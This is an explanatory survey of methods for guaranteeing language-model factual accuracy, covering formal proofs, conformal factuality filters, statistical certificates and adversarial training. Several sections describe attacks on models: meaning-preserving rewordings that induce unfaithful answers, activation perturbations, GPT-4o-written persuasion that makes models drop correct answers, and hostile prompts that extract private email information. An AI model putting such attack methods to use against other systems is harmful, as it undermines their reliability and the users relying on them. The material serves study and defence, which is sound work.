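Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that mathematical proof is the only way to guarantee control over an AI system more intelligent than people. Even such a system can't prove a false theorem, and proofs are easy to check. One proof checker is 300 lines of Python. AI would write both the program and the proof of its safety, and people would control the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro say the specification could require truthfulness, and that anyone who wants to be sure an AI system never lies should run only versions that provably never do. A system that met this requirement could still make sincere mistakes, because the requirement covers only honesty.

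Tegmark and Omohundro base their argument that proof is necessary on Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every situation allowed by a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there is some way to violate it. This reasoning doesn't help with ordinary facts. The axioms of mathematics allow a world in which Sydney is the capital of Australia, so nobody can prove from them that the capital is Canberra, but that is no reason to doubt it. To prove it, someone has to add a premise about Australia, and the proof is only as reliable as that premise.

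*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more flexible framework with three parts: a specification of acceptable effects, a mathematical model of the world, and a verifier that checks the AI system against both. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a proof that harm is impossible. The paper ranks world models by how much safety they would provide. The highest level needs no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. Mathematical claims meet this standard, but claims about treaties and rivers don't. The paper also acknowledges that "never lies" is hard to specify, for much the same reasons as "never gives harmful advice": the terms have disputed edge cases, and researchers have no reliable way to extract a system's beliefs.

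Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that proofs are about symbols, not the world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars, engineers used formal verification to check its landing software for internal bugs, but this didn't prove that the landing would succeed, because a broken transistor could still have caused it to fail. Dickson argued that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules from which to derive such a guarantee, and that even if they did, nobody could collect enough data about the starting conditions. For example, Google researchers spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

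One of his examples is a chatbot that provably never misinforms anyone. Its developers would have to predict who might read each answer and how they might use it. They would also need a definition of misinformation that covers genuine photographs presented in a misleading context.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence of the framework, accepts that every guarantee is relative to a model of the world but argues that the model needs to be sound, not exact. If a model predicts that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, a guarantee based on that limit holds as long as the temperature does stay below it, even if nobody knows the exact temperature. For the same reason, the model doesn't need complete data about the starting conditions. The developers can also monitor the system while it runs and switch to a safer backup if measurements fall outside the predicted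 range.

A critic quoted in the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that limits of this kind are feasible and still tight enough to be useful. The critic also said that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This is overstated, because a guarantee depends on its world model, and monitoring can reveal errors in that model. The first objection is harder to answer, since limits wide enough to be safe may be too wide to rule anything out.

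### How the dispute applies to facts

Dickson's argument from complexity is weaker for factual claims than for safety. Checking the year of a treaty doesn't require simulating a human body or predicting what readers will do with the answer. Putting a photograph in a misleading context is a real problem, but a true caption would still be accurate.

His argument about data is stronger for factual claims. An engineer can predict how a drone will fall from the laws of physics and a few measurements. For most factual questions, those laws help little and the answer has to come from data. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly concede in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic to people, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

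They also hope that a world model can be much simpler than the AI system it helps to check, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well. History and geography can't be simplified this way, because no short set of rules generates facts such as the dates of treaties. A world model for these subjects would have to list facts individually, as an encyclopedia does, and it would contain the same kinds of mistakes.

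Using limits instead of exact values also works for facts, as the river gauge example shows. Tegmark and Omohundro list provably valid sensors among the problems that still need solving, and progress on them would make such proofs more trustworthy. But many facts are not quantities. If the evidence shows only that Australia's capital is either Canberra or Sydney, a sound system has to give both names or abstain. A chatbot that often abstains has little use, even though a safety engineer may accept a system that often refuses to act.

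Dickson also pointed out that a user can't confirm that the chatbot at the other end of an internet connection is the one described in a proof. This is a serious problem for proofs about a whole model but matters much less for a proof about a single answer, because that proof can be sent with the answer and checked on the user's own computer. The user still has to trust the proof's premises, but can at least read them.

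Making premises explicit is the best argument for the guaranteed-safety approach, and it applies fully to factual claims. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every way of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model puts those assumptions where other people can challenge them. It also lets people calculate how uncertainty builds up. If a proof uses n premises and each has a probability of at most ε of being false, then

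probability that the conclusion is true ≥ 1 − n·ε

The formula holds even if the errors are related, since the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is. With two premises from a database in which 1% of entries are wrong, the conclusion is at least 98% likely to be true. With 20, that minimum falls to 80%. The error rate can't be derived by logic, so someone has to estimate it by checking a sample of entries against the world.

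## Guarantees that hold with a stated probability

Checking a sample of a model's answers can give a mathematical guarantee without a rulebook or a translation into logic. The guarantee is weaker than a proof because it allows a stated share of the answers to be wrong.

### Filtering an answer claim by claim

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, adapted a statistical technique called conformal prediction, which uses a model's errors on known cases to limit its errors on new ones. Their method, conformal factuality, deletes doubtful claims from an answer until the rest is probably all true. It needs a calibration set, which is a set of questions for which people have checked every claim in the model's answers. It works as follows:

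1. A language model splits each answer into separate claims.
2. A scoring function rates the confidence of each claim. The score that worked best has GPT-4 answer the question five more times and counts how often the new answers support the claim.
3. For each labelled question, a program finds the lowest threshold at which every remaining claim is correct.
4. The program chooses one of these thresholds, based on the permitted error rate, and deletes all claims that score below it from new answers. A language model joins the remaining claims into a text.

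Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and a labelled biography makes four claims. The birthplace (0.96) and profession (0.90) are right, an award (0.74) is wrong, and a book title (0.60) is right. The threshold for this biography is 0.75, the lowest that removes the award. It also removes the book title, which is correct.

With n labelled questions and a permitted error rate α, the program sorts the n thresholds from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

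k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

For 99 labelled questions and an error rate of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest threshold is 0.82, the filter removes every claim scored below 0.82 from new answers.

A new question also has a threshold of its own, although nobody knows it. If the question comes from the same source as the labelled ones, its threshold is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible positions among the other 99. In 90 of those positions it is no higher than 0.82, and the filter then keeps only correct claims. Therefore

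probability that every remaining claim is correct ≥ 1 − α.

This argument holds even if the scores are random, but the threshold would then be so high that little text survived. With n labelled questions, α can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1). The lowest error rate that can be guaranteed with 99 questions is therefore 1%, and a rate of one in 10,000 needs at least 9,999 questions.

### What the 90% refers to

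The percentage applies to whole answers. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that a target of 90% doesn't mean that 90% of the claims in an answer are true. An answer with nineteen true claims and one false one counts as a failure, and an empty answer counts as a success. Suppose the filter empties 40 answers out of 100, and 10 of the other 60 contain a false claim. The guarantee holds, even though one in six non-empty answers contains a false claim.

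The 90% is also an average over questions. If four fifths of the questions concern famous people and the filtered answers to those questions are correct 97.5% of the time, the filtered answers about everyone else need to be correct only 60% of the time for the average to reach 90%. The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets too. A developer who labels 99 questions once and keeps the resulting threshold will usually get a true success rate between 83% and 95%.

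The theorem requires the labelled and new questions to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, as when someone draws them all at random from one pool. An adversary who picks questions because they cause failures breaks this condition, so the guarantee no longer applies. Questions about popular misconceptions would suit such an adversary, because a model that has learned one may repeat it in all five extra answers and so give it a high score.

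The calibration labels must also be correct. *IntroConformal* (2026) tested a related filter on models that describe images, and flipped 15% of the labels at random. Errors stayed below the permitted rate, but the filter abstained on 77% of cases instead of 25%. The random flips made the model look less reliable than it was, so the threshold rose. If labellers shared a misconception with the model, however, they would mark its false claims as true, and the threshold would be too low.

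### How much text survives

Mohri and Hashimoto took 50 questions from each of three collections and checked GPT-4's answers by hand, using Google. The approximate results with the best scoring function were:

| Questions | Answers with no false claim, before filtering | After filtering | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short biographies | 25% | 80% | half |
| Questions people typed into Google | 78% | 93% | a quarter |
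| Competition mathematics | 75% | 90% | a tenth |

In one mathematics problem, GPT-4 had to add i⁵, i⁻²⁵ and i⁴⁵, and calculated the second as i instead of −i. The filter deleted that step and left a correct but unfinished solution. The filter deleted everything in the biography of a Colombian high jumper, and the reply recommended a search engine.

The filter can remove much more text than this. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, applied it to medical answers by GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and weaker model. At the 90% level, it kept only 24% of the claims on average. A learned combination of four scores raised this to 39%. At the same level, the filter would remove less text if the model were more accurate or if the score separated true claims from false ones more reliably.

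### Adapting the guarantee to the question

Ideally, the 90% guarantee would hold for each question separately. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that no method can achieve this exactly from a finite sample without strong assumptions. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) proves a guarantee that holds within each group of questions, provided the groups are chosen in advance. The developer has to know which groups matter and label enough questions in each.

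Cherian and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo write biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages. When they used the same score threshold for everyone to decide which claims to keep, reliability varied with page views and was substantially lower for obscure people. A threshold that depended on page views gave the promised reliability in every group by keeping more claims about popular people and fewer about obscure ones. But the scores were so weakly related to truth that the researchers had to redefine success as at most three false claims per biography.

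They also let the promised probability vary. When asked how often people need a shingles vaccine, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote a short paragraph. A 90% guarantee required deleting nearly all of it, while a 63% guarantee left it almost intact. The adaptive method picks a level that should preserve at least 70% of the claims and reports that level to the reader. On the medical questions, the reported levels ranged from 50% to 85% and matched how often the filtered answers were free of unsupported claims.

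A stated 63% is more informative than a fluent paragraph with no warning, but a patient still can't tell which claim to doubt. The figures also depend on labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which compared each claim with a reference answer. Another language model had written many of those references. The probabilities therefore describe agreement with the references, some of which may be wrong.

### Keeping the steps of an argument together

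Deleting claims one by one suits biographies, where most facts stand alone, better than calculations, where later steps rely on earlier ones. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the original filter removes a correct calculation of a slope but keeps the next line, which sets "these" two slopes equal.

Their method has GPT-4o graph which claims depend on which, and keeps a claim only if it also keeps everything the claim depends on. An answer counts as correct only if each step follows from the steps before it, the question and accepted background knowledge. On competition mathematics, the method reached 90% correctness by this stricter standard while keeping close to 80% of the claims. But only 64% of the error-free answers at that level contained the correct final answer, the same share as with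 the original filter.

GPT models made errors on 28% of the problems when they started without a draft, 17% when they completed a solution from the original filter, and about 11% when they completed a coherent filtered solution. The guarantee doesn't cover the steps they added. The approach also depends on the graph, and GPT-4o had trouble producing one for long solutions. For biographies it produced nonsensical graphs, some with claims that depended on each other in a circle.

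### When conditions change

Many chatbots now use retrieval: they search for documents and answer from them. A filter can then score each claim by how well the documents support it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested such filters in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* under favorable conditions, where the reference text always contained enough information to answer the question.

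They first calibrated the filter on claims written by GPT-4, then applied it to claims written by a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. The share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, especially at strict levels and in mathematics. With some scoring functions, the filter still met the target for this model but removed many more true claims, and these functions behaved differently with other models.

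In another test, Chen and colleagues replaced 10% to 50% of the true claims with plausible falsehoods, and the share of fully correct answers dropped sharply. Adding enough falsehoods to the calibration set restored the guarantee, but the filter then returned many more empty answers because the scores did not distinguish the falsehoods from true claims. A developer would also have to guess how common such falsehoods will be, and guessing too low left the results far below the target.

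A larger model doesn't necessarily give better scores. A small program trained only to judge whether a document supports a sentence matched or beat the language models as a scorer, using less than a hundredth of the computation. The guarantee still depends on the calibration data.

The retrieval step can also invalidate the guarantee. In *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) used conformal prediction to select passages likely to come from the right source. This improved answers by up to 6% on some collections, but the guarantee didn't hold in general because some retrieval setups break exchangeability.

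Changing a model's settings can invalidate the calibration even if the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) varied the numerical precision of the weights and the temperature (how randomly the software picks each token) in eight small models after calibration. Tests that kept the settings fixed substantially overstated how reliable the models would be after a change. A company that regularly updates its chatbot would therefore need to recalibrate after each update, using newly labeled answers from the updated model.

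### Certifying accuracy over a distribution of questions

Conformal factuality changes a model's answers, but another approach leaves them unchanged and calculates limits on how often they are right. *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2024) starts from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between entries, such as a drug and a disease it treats. A program follows a random path of links and turns it into a multiple-choice question that the model can answer only by combining several facts. It adds passages containing those facts, sometimes in shuffled order and with a distractor, a passage about a related but irrelevant entry.

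There are far too many possible prompts to test them all, but the program can draw as many random ones as needed. If a model answers k of n correctly, a standard formula, the Clopper–Pearson interval, gives lower and upper limits on its accuracy over the whole distribution. For example, 225 correct answers out of 250 give limits of 85.6% and 93.4%. Limits calculated this way contain the true accuracy at least 95% of the time.

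Each certificate in the study used 250 prompts and covered the questions that start from one entry in the graph. The average limits for four models from 2024 were:

| Model | General knowledge | With distractors and shuffling | Medicine | With distractors and shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80–89% | 64–75% | 97–100% | 92–98% |
| GPT-4o | 80–89% | 62–74% | 97–100% | 85–95% |
| Phi-3 (14 billion parameters) | 54–66% | 33–45% | 93–98% | 75–85% |
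| Llama (11 billion parameters) | 50–63% | 33–45% | 91–97% | 84–92% |

On a fixed set of medical questions without distractors, Phi-3 scored 98% and Llama 97%. With distractors, Llama was clearly better on average. Current models would probably do better, but the results show how much the choice of distribution matters.

The prompts include the necessary passages, so the certificates mostly measure reading comprehension and give little information about how accurately a model answers from memory. The 2026 conference version has a more accurate title, *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models*. The graph also supplies the answers that count as correct, including any that are out of date.

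Certifying very low error rates takes many samples. A model that answers all 250 prompts correctly has a lower limit of only 98.5% on its accuracy. Certifying an error rate of at most 1 in 10,000 would take about 37,000 correct answers in a row. This is feasible when a program can check the answers but expensive when people must.

In *Lumos* (2025), Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues introduce a programming language for defining such distributions, so testers don't have to build each one from scratch. The language can also express earlier certificates for fairness and for harmful replies in long conversations. Chaudhary and colleagues argue that statistical certificates are the strongest guarantees attainable for deployed models, because verifiers that analyse the network don't scale and some inputs will always cause failures. Their argument is reasonable for a whole model, but a solver can give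 a stronger guarantee for a single answer when someone has written down the rules.

A tester can include hostile prompts in the distribution. Using one such distribution, Chaudhary and colleagues found with 95% confidence that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information. The certificate covers only the kinds of attack the tester included, in the proportions the tester chose. A real attacker can invent another kind, or find one prompt that works and keep using it.

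## Training on questions that make the model state falsehoods

Statistical certificates measure how often a model fails under attack, while adversarial training uses the failures to improve the model.

### The objective and the loop

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that make a model's average loss small, where the loss measures how wrong an output is. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, changed this goal for image classifiers to:

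min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a picture, y its correct label, δ a change to the picture, and S the set of changes the adversary may make, such as shifting every pixel by a tiny amount. For each picture, the adversary picks the allowed change that raises the loss L the most. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the average of these losses as small as possible. Suppose one set of parameters gives a loss of 0.1 on ordinary pictures and 5 on the worst altered ones, while another gives 0.3 and 0.8. Adversarial training would select the second set, whereas ordinary training would select the first.

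If the worst loss were close to zero for every picture, no allowed change could fool the network. But nobody can calculate the worst loss exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with a search. Mądry and colleagues started from a random change, took repeated small steps in the direction that raised the loss, and moved back into S whenever a step left it. They ran this search from 100,000 starting points on each of five pictures. The final losses for each picture were close together, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the search rarely misses a much worse change. Against the researchers' strongest attacks, the trained networks correctly labelled over 89% of handwritten digits and 46% of small photographs.

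For a language model, the same idea becomes a loop:

1. Search for inputs on which the current model fails.
2. Label each one with a correct response.
3. Train the model on these examples together with ordinary data.
4. Attack the new model and repeat.

The last step matters because the new model may have learned to resist only the attacks that beat the old one.

### Getting a correct answer for every question

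A photograph of a cat with slightly altered pixels still shows a cat, so one human label covers every change in S. Factual questions have no such shortcut. If Q is the set of all questions and a(q) is the correct answer to question q, the objective for factual accuracy would be:

min over θ of max over q in Q of L(θ, q, a(q))

The adversary may now ask anything, including questions with false premises, and somebody has to supply a correct answer to whatever it asks.

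One solution is to allow only rewordings of questions whose answers are already known. *SECA* (2025) treats the search for such rewordings as a constrained optimisation problem, in which the new prompt must stay close in meaning to the original and be something a person might plausibly write. A language model proposes rewordings, a checker rejects those that alter the meaning so that the original answer remains correct, and the search keeps the one that makes a wrong answer most likely. This method can only expose errors on questions that somebody has already answered.

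*Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from a known answer, such as a person's name, and uses one model in two roles. The proposer searches the web for facts about the answer and writes a difficult question with that answer. The solver tries to answer the question using its own searches. If the solver succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts, the proposer's reward is 1 − p.

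With these rules alone, the proposer could win by writing questions that don't match their supposed answers. To prevent this, Lu and colleagues first give the solver the documents the proposer found, mixed with some irrelevant ones, and discard the question if the solver can't reach the expected answer. This check can't catch errors in the documents. It may also pass a question that has several right answers, because the documents point to the intended one.

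Models trained this way improved on a range of benchmarks for search agents. Those benchmarks measure how well a model finds answers to hard questions, so they give little information about how well it would resist a determined attacker.

### A test written to defeat GPT-3

The best-known adversarial test of truthfulness is TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021. They wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a superstition or misconception, tested them on GPT-3, and dropped most of those it answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more that they expected to cause errors, without testing them on the model.

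The best model tested in the TruthfulQA paper answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones of the same design. This makes sense, since a model that imitates human writing better also imitates its mistakes better.

TruthfulQA no longer measures the truthfulness of frontier models. It selected many of its questions for their effect on a model from 2020, and the questions and reference answers have been public for five years, so current models may have seen them in training. Its fixed list of questions is also equivalent to a single round of searching and labelling in the training loop, and it would need new rounds against new models to stay difficult.

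### People, models and internal activations

Human adversaries can try any idea that occurs to them and can usually tell whether it worked, but they are much slower than models that generate attacks. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) compared several such models on questions that came with a document. The attacker could reword the question but not change the document. An attack succeeded if the target model's answer was no longer faithful to the document and a language-model judge rated the reworded question as having the same meaning as the original.

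Success rates varied widely by attack method. On financial documents, replacing individual tokens succeeded in 5% of the cases that Llama 3.1 8B, a small openly available model, had previously answered faithfully. A language model that rewrote whole questions and learned from a judge's feedback succeeded in 17%, and a version of *SECA*'s search in 34%. Token replacement also tended to produce odd sentences that few users would type.

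Commercial models were vulnerable too. With the best attack on each collection, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini became unfaithful in 24% of cases on general topics, 25% on finance and 70% on a third collection, whose documents are deliberately false. The 70% figure is misleading as a measure of accuracy, because a faithful answer to those documents is false and an unfaithful one may be true. Almost a quarter of the successful attacks on commercial models involved a refusal or a hedge, which is not necessarily a false statement. Sharma and colleagues tested mostly small models without extended reasoning, so the leading models of late 2026 may be more resistant.

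An attacker can also directly change a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, instead of changing the question. Like pixels, activations can change by tiny amounts, so the attacker can calculate which changes make a false answer more likely and apply them. This usually takes much less work than writing and testing thousands of questions.

However, as with regions of embeddings, the altered activations may not correspond to any question a person could ask. They may also correspond to a question with a different correct answer, in which case training on them would teach the model a mistake. Keeping the changes small reduces both risks but also limits what the attack can find.

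### An attempt at very high reliability

One of the most thorough experiments with human adversaries, reported in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), concerned descriptions of injury rather than facts. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built a system that read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth, which was not supposed to introduce any new injury to a character. One model wrote candidate sentences, and a second model, the classifier, scored how likely each was to contain an injury. The system rejected any sentence that scored above a threshold. A failure was an injury that the classifier let through.

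They trained the first classifier on 166,210 labelled passages and then attacked it in three rounds:

- Contractors wrote passages by hand while watching the classifier's score. They could submit a passage if they thought it described an injury and the score was below 5%. This produced 1,492 training examples.
- GPT-3 paraphrased successful attacks, and people labelled the paraphrases that still got past the classifier. This added 12,514 examples.
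- Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the score. This added 4,904 examples.

After each round they trained a new classifier on all the examples so far. They then measured how long contractors needed, on average, to find a failure:

| Method of attack | First classifier | Final classifier |
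|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. Adversarial training roughly doubled the time with either method. Classifiers trained only on handwritten and paraphrased attacks were also harder to beat with the tool, so the defence transferred to some extent.

The training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. The first and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries in the test set. They missed so few mainly because the threshold was very strict, rejecting any sentence with an estimated injury risk above about 0.2%. As a result, the classifiers wrongly rejected about a quarter of harmless passages, both before and after adversarial training.

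Despite this caution, readers liked the filtered sentences about as much as unfiltered ones, because the system could keep generating sentences until one passed, and a story can continue in many harmless ways. But a factual question often has only one right answer. If a filter wrongly rejects that answer, generating another won't help, so the same caution would do far more harm to a factual chatbot.

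Finding failures by hand is also slow. At 26 minutes each, 5,000 more would take about 2,200 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for one person. Checking a factual claim may take longer than checking whether a sentence describes an injury, because it may require research rather than just a careful reading. If training succeeds, new failures will also take longer and longer to find.

### What the researchers concluded later

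The team had hoped to build a system that never produced text describing an injury, as far as they could tell. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), Daniel Ziegler wrote that they "fell well short of that target" and that their original announcement had been too positive. After publication, a colleague used the tool for about 40 minutes and produced a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave the passage a 0.10% chance of containing an injury.

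Ziegler suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning telltale signs of the contractors' examples. Many contractors had found a simple trick and kept using it, and the team had updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool. More frequent updates might have forced the contractors to find new tricks. Most of their examples were also borderline cases, such as a hint that somebody had been hurt the day before, so the classifier had little training on blatant ones.

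The classifier may also have been too small to learn from the examples. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it labelled as harmless more than 99% of the tool-assisted passages held out from training, although most of them described injuries. For these reasons, Ziegler did not think the project proved that adversarial training fails. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, he called the results "a little bit disappointing" and said that other kinds of attack probably still worked.

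Ziegler had wanted to study how to prevent catastrophes that a capable AI system might cause deliberately. He concluded that the task was a poor model of that problem, because the classifier often failed by misunderstanding a sentence. This makes the project more relevant to factual accuracy, since most factual errors also come from incompetence.

### Few experiments train and test on factual errors

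A convincing experiment would find a model's factual errors automatically, train the model on them, and then test it with a kind of attack not used in training. Very few experiments from 2025 and 2026 come close to this. Sharma and colleagues found failures automatically but left adversarial training to future work. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends adversarial training but illustrates the benefit with an imagined exchange about a fictional bank.

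Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs*, trained models on their own failures. They asked six models yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medicine and hate speech, then tried over four rounds to persuade them to abandon correct answers. GPT-4o wrote the persuasive messages, which used repetition, logic, credibility or emotion. For each model, they took 500 cases in which it had abandoned a correct answer, trained it on 400 and kept 100 for testing. They also tested instructing each model to maintain correct answers.

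| Model | No defence | Instruction only | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7% | 72.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 33.1% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.2% | 41.8% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1% | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.1% | 24.5% | 11.5% |

The figures give the share of cases in which persuasion did not turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Training made GPT-4o-mini almost immune, but the instruction alone had already produced most of that improvement. For both Llama models, the instruction worked much better than training. The comparison between models is not entirely fair, because Huang and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service and the others with a method that adjusts only a small set of added parameters.

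The test cases used the same kinds of persuasion as the training cases, so the results don't show whether the defence would work against other kinds. The measure would also give a score of 100% to a model that never changed its answer, even if the model ignored users who correctly pointed out its mistakes.

Evidence from models that answer questions about images is mildly encouraging. *Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) trained an attacker and a defender together on such questions. The defender's scores on two standard hallucination tests rose by 2.88 and 1.68 points. Its score on a test of expert reasoning also rose, from 20.67% to 25.33%, so the training did not seem to damage its general ability. These tests were separate from the training, but they contained ordinary questions rather than new attacks.

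Researchers have used self-play, in which models create their own attacks, more for reasoning and safety than for factual accuracy. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), one model alternates between writing harmful requests and responding to them. In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026), a model corrupts part of its own correct solution and then learns to recover from the error. As it gets better at recovering, it has to find more effective corruptions.

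Such training can break down if one side becomes too strong. In *Seirênes* (2026), an adversary writes misleading hints and gets a large reward only when the model solves a problem without the hint but fails with it. This stops the adversary from being penalised for failing to mislead the model on problems that are too easy. The two reasoning methods also rely on problems whose final answers a program can check. Most factual questions have no such program, which may partly explain why similar experiments on facts are rare.

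### Why the search never finishes

Even a successful defence covers only the attacks that developers trained against and similar ones. *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) notes that adding adversarial examples to the training data gives no guarantee against new kinds of attack. Training can also leave rarely triggered behaviour unchanged, because the search for adversarial examples may never produce the trigger.

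Christiano illustrated the problem with a calculation. If the Nth failure appears after 2ᴺ seconds of searching, the tenth appears after about 17 minutes and the twentieth after 12 days. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, which is between 2²⁴ and 2²⁵, so a year of searching finds 24 failures, and a second year finds only one more.

A popular model's users can easily test it for longer than its developers do, even without meaning to. If a million people each used the model for the equivalent of a full year, and their questions were as good at finding failures as the developers' tests, they would find 44 failures, including 20 that the developers would have missed after searching for a year.

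The illustration leaves out the possibility that training on one failure also fixes others. Ziegler and colleagues saw some of this when training on handwritten attacks also made tool-assisted attacks harder. How much this happens with facts probably depends on the type of error. Training on a few hundred misconceptions might make a model more sceptical of popular sayings in general, but correcting the date of one treaty doesn't teach it the date of another.

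A model trained on a thousand corrected dates could learn to be less confident about dates. This would prevent many false answers, but the model would also decline some questions it would have answered correctly. Tests of resistance to attack therefore need to count refusals as well as false answers.

### Making the adversary's job easier

In response, Christiano proposes giving the adversary more help, such as transparency tools that would save it from having to try one question after another. The highlighting in Redwood's tool was a simple version of this.

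Christiano warned that repeating this many times could backfire. If developers keep removing the failures their tools reveal, the model's remaining failures may be exactly the ones the tools can't reveal. He thought developers with any doubts about their methods should treat a serious failure found this way as a near miss and rethink the project.

Another option is relaxed adversarial training, in which the adversary only has to describe a situation where the model would fail. For example, nobody can yet write a question that quotes next year's court rulings, but an adversary can describe "a question about a ruling issued after the model's training". *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* calls such a description a pseudo-input. An overseer estimates how likely the description is to apply and how likely the model is to fail if it does. With α as the description, the model's penalty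 is:

max over α of P(α) × P(failure | α)

If 2% of users' questions concern recent rulings and the model would answer 30% of those falsely, this description gives a penalty of 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006. The model's overall error rate must then be at least 0.6%. The model would be trained to reduce this penalty even though nobody had written any of the questions. Letting the adversary change the model's activations relaxes its task in a similar way, because it doesn't need to find words that would produce those activations.

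Christiano set two conditions for this to work. The model must be able to avoid failing on every permitted pseudo-input without much difficulty, and the adversary must be able to find a pseudo-input that causes a failure if one exists. The first condition rules out descriptions such as "a question that this model answers falsely", since any model that makes errors would fail on it. Multiplying by P(α) reduces this problem, because the penalty for that description would equal the model's overall error rate.

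The harder task is estimating P(failure | α) without actual questions to test. The proposal gives this task to an amplified version of the model, with people involved at least at the start. This could work for a requirement such as never deceiving anyone, if the overseer can see how the model chooses its answers. It is less promising for factual errors, because copies of the model are likely to share its false beliefs and so underestimate how often it is wrong.

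The proposal aims to prevent only "unacceptable" behaviour, and it classes honest mistakes like these as acceptable. To use it for factual accuracy, developers would need an overseer that knows more about the subject than the model does.

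## Training against false premises and misleading documents

A model that can answer a question correctly can still get it wrong when something in its input is misleading. Adversarial training is better suited to these errors than to gaps in knowledge. Developers can take a question that the model answers correctly, add something misleading, and keep the original answer as the label. They don't need an overseer who can answer questions that the model can't.

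Input can mislead a model in several ways:

- A question may contain a false premise. For example, a user writes, "As we know, the first successful human organ transplant was a heart", and asks who performed the first heart transplant. The first successful organ transplant was in fact a kidney.
- A retrieved document may be misleading or irrelevant. A model that searches for the winner of this year's city marathon may find a report on last year's race.
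- New wording may change the answer even though the meaning stays the same. A model might correctly report a company's profit when a user asks "What was the profit in 2023?" but not when the user asks "How much profit did it make in 2023?"

### False premises stated as common knowledge

*AdversaRiskQA* (Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 400 questions like the one about transplants: 200 on health, 100 on finance and 100 on law. Half of the questions in each field require specialised knowledge. GPT-5-mini judged whether a reader of each reply would realise that the premise was false, and its judgements matched those of people on 90–95% of a sample.

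| Model | Premises corrected, all questions | Premises corrected, without questions that caused invalid replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 78.2% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.5% | 76.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 71.0% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.3% | 85.5% |

Most of Qwen3-Next-80B's failures were invalid replies, which were empty, repeated the question or contained stray formatting instructions. These failures don't show that the model accepted the false premise. Many invalid replies were to questions about police powers or medical treatment, which may have triggered safety filters.

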